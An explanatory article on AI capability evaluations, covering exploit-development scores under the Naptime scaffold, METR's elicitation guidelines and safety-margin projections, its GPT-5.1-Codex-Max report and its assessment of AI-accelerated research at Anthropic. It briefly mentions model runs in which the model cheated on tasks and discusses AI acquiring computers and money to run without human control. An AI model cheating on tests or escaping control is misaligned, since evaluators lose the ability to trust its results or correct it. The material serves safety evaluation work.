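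Project Zero's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, use tools and make up to 20 separate attempts, which the scaffold checked automatically. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. Part of the gain came from the extra attempts, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo show.

| Test group | Meta's result | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
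|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with a flaw in the test fixed | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold produced most of the improvement even with one attempt. On the memory corruption tests, 20 attempts with the original prompt did slightly better than one attempt with Naptime, although Glazunov and Brand had also improved the detection of successes there. Many of those tests had an unintended easy solution, and removing it cut the best score from 0.76 to 0.55. An attacker who can check each answer can also try 20 times, so a safety test should allow for repeated attempts. But comparing a score from repeated attempts with tools to a single-attempt score without them exaggerates the effect of the tools.

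A weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardly benefited, scoring 0.04 on the buffer overflow tests with one Naptime attempt. Small changes in wording also affected scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the same tests after 20 attempts, and 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence making the goal explicit.

The AI Security Institute found that models completed 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" in exploit development. The model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving it only to participants in a restricted programme.

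### How evaluators look for a model's best performance

In March 2024, METR (2024) published example guidelines for elicitation. The tester starts with the best scaffold and tools available and improves the agent on a set of practice tasks. The final score comes from a separate set of tasks, to keep the tester from tuning the agent to the test.

The tester then reads the records of failed runs and asks whether a little more work would have fixed each one. If the scaffold cut off the instructions, or the agent waited for help from a user who was not there, the tester fixes the fault and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, the run still counts as a failure, provided the tester tried seriously to overcome such problems during practice. Some fixes help on one task and harm another. For example, an agent that checks every step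 may avoid mistakes but run out of its computing budget. The tester can correct such a failure, or try to fix the problem during practice and accept the failures that remain.

Finally, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that their allowance for later gains is large enough. METR recommends checking both statements later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing later agents with the projection. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation under the guidelines when it published them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

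In a companion experiment, METR (2024) tested how much such work can add. On 195 fairly easy tasks, an agent using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded 5% of the time. With the same simple scaffold, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time. Success rose to 38% when METR added better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, though this gain was small enough to be due to chance. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Safety tests should therefore allow for much larger later gains in an unfinished model than in one that its developer has already trained to work as an agent.

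Tests can also understate a model's ability by limiting its computing budget. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, the AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens of output in its cyber tests. When the institute allowed more, the models could carry out attacks that would take people longer. The industry association techUK reports the institute's finding that scaffolds remain a key factor in advancing what the best AI systems can do.

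### How a safety margin works

Even careful testers cannot try scaffolds that do not exist yet. In a protocol published alongside the guidelines, METR (2024) proposed adjusting the measured score for later gains and comparing the adjusted score with a danger threshold. The difference between the measured and adjusted scores is the *safety margin*.

For example, suppose a tester measures a model's time horizon as 3 hours, with a plausible range up to 5 hours, and experts judge that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous. The tester starts from 5 hours to allow for measurement error and assumes that better scaffolds could double it. The adjusted horizon is 10 hours, so the model passes.

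The developer will also train new models. If each new generation starts from the adjusted horizon and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time left before a model could reach the threshold is

d × log₂(T / (g × m)),

where *m* is the cautious measurement, *g* is the assumed gain and *T* is the threshold. With *m* at 5 hours, *T* at 20 hours and *d* at six months, the choice of *g* has a large effect.

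| Assumed gain from later scaffolds | Adjusted horizon | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | Pass | 12 months |
| 2 times | 10 hours | Pass | 6 months |
| 3 times | 15 hours | Pass | 2.5 months |
| 4 times | 20 hours | Fail | None |

The tester should repeat the test well before the time runs out. If progress speeds up and the horizon doubles every three months, every figure in the last column halves.

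### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

METR used similar reasoning in November 2025 to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the danger that AI could make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, and the danger that AI could acquire and defend the computers and money it needs to run without human control. Either could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR assessed the next six months of OpenAI's development as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself.

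METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of current horizon and past growth rate, then projected each one to April 2026. It started each projection 60 days early in case OpenAI had already had equally capable models for that long. In 97.5% of the projections, the horizon stayed below 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours.

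METR judged that agents with a 20-hour horizon would still be unlikely to cause either danger. It argued that making researchers ten times as productive would require automating engineering almost completely, because in at least some areas checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth as long as writing it. It had also found that agents do worse in real work than on its tests.

In the report, METR tested whether the measured horizon might be far too low. The horizon rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks and counted the runs in which the model cheated as successful. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. This fits its later finding that commercial scaffolds did no better than its own.

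METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, which METR did not verify. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of METR's conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

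The projection assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing. METR later measured OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, at about six and a half hours, well within the bound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, reached about twelve hours, which would have been close to the bound based on OpenAI's past progress.

### Who should choose the assumed gain

The developer knows most about its model and internal tools, but it profits from an early release, which gives it a reason to assume a small gain from later tools. Outside evaluators have less reason to do so, but they may have little time and access. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and learned partway through that a bug might have affected its results. A sensible compromise would be for an outside body to set the assumed gain before the test, using evidence from the developer, and to revise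 it as it measures the gains from later scaffolds.

Too large a margin is also harmful, because it delays useful models, including ones that help defenders repair software. If nearly every new model fails, developers will also face pressure to change the threshold. METR therefore suggested that when a model fails an early, cautious test, developers should often pause for better tests before paying for expensive protections. It acknowledged that developers might then design the new tests to get the result they want.

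The right margin depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a model that later tools make dangerous does 100. If the delay would prevent the larger harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that later tools will make the model dangerous is above 1%. Now suppose the developer hosts the model, and retesting would prevent 80% of the larger harm. That leaves 20 units, so a delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%. With the same beliefs about future scaffolds, a developer should therefore use a larger margin before publishing weights than before offering a hosted service.

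Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test their most advanced models for severe risks. Their elicitation should match what misusers could realistically achieve, with scaffolds and tools that match those the developer expects people to use. They must also leave a margin for inadequate elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the code does not fix the size of the margin.

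METR has written a template safety policy with deliberately cautious thresholds for companies whose models are less advanced. A company that adopts it and uses agent benchmarks commits to trying several scaffolds and to forecasting how much training compute would take its models past the thresholds.

Anthropic can reach one threshold in its July 2026 policy because of a forecast, before any existing model has passed a test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when Anthropic has observed or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve, compared with the rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research.

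### Measuring a whole company

A test of one model in one scaffold cannot show how much faster a company works when its staff use many agents, internal tools and unreleased models every day. It also does not measure what agents can do as a group. In 2026, agents working together did things that single-agent tests had not shown.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure a company's use of AI as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models.

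METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent unreleased internal models were added.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's older models had scored too low. If Anthropic had tested those models with poorer scaffolds, for example, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing.

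METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so how well the result applies to messier work is uncertain.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated what a doubling would imply about Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through both more computing and better methods, so if growth in computing stays the same, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

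√(labour × experimental computing).

With the same computing, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised the estimate for doubling to about ten times, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Such a large gain in labour would only double the pace because research also depends on computing, which grows more slowly than labour.

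Anthropic's staff informally estimated a roughly twelvefold gain, but this is weak confirmation. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Readers cannot check METR's main conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Evidence about a company's best internal tools helps safety evaluators for the same reason it helps competitors, so this conflict is likely to recur.

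The assessment also implies that any safety margin Anthropic had based on its pace before October 2025 would have run out in about half the expected time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall pace and its expectations for future models.
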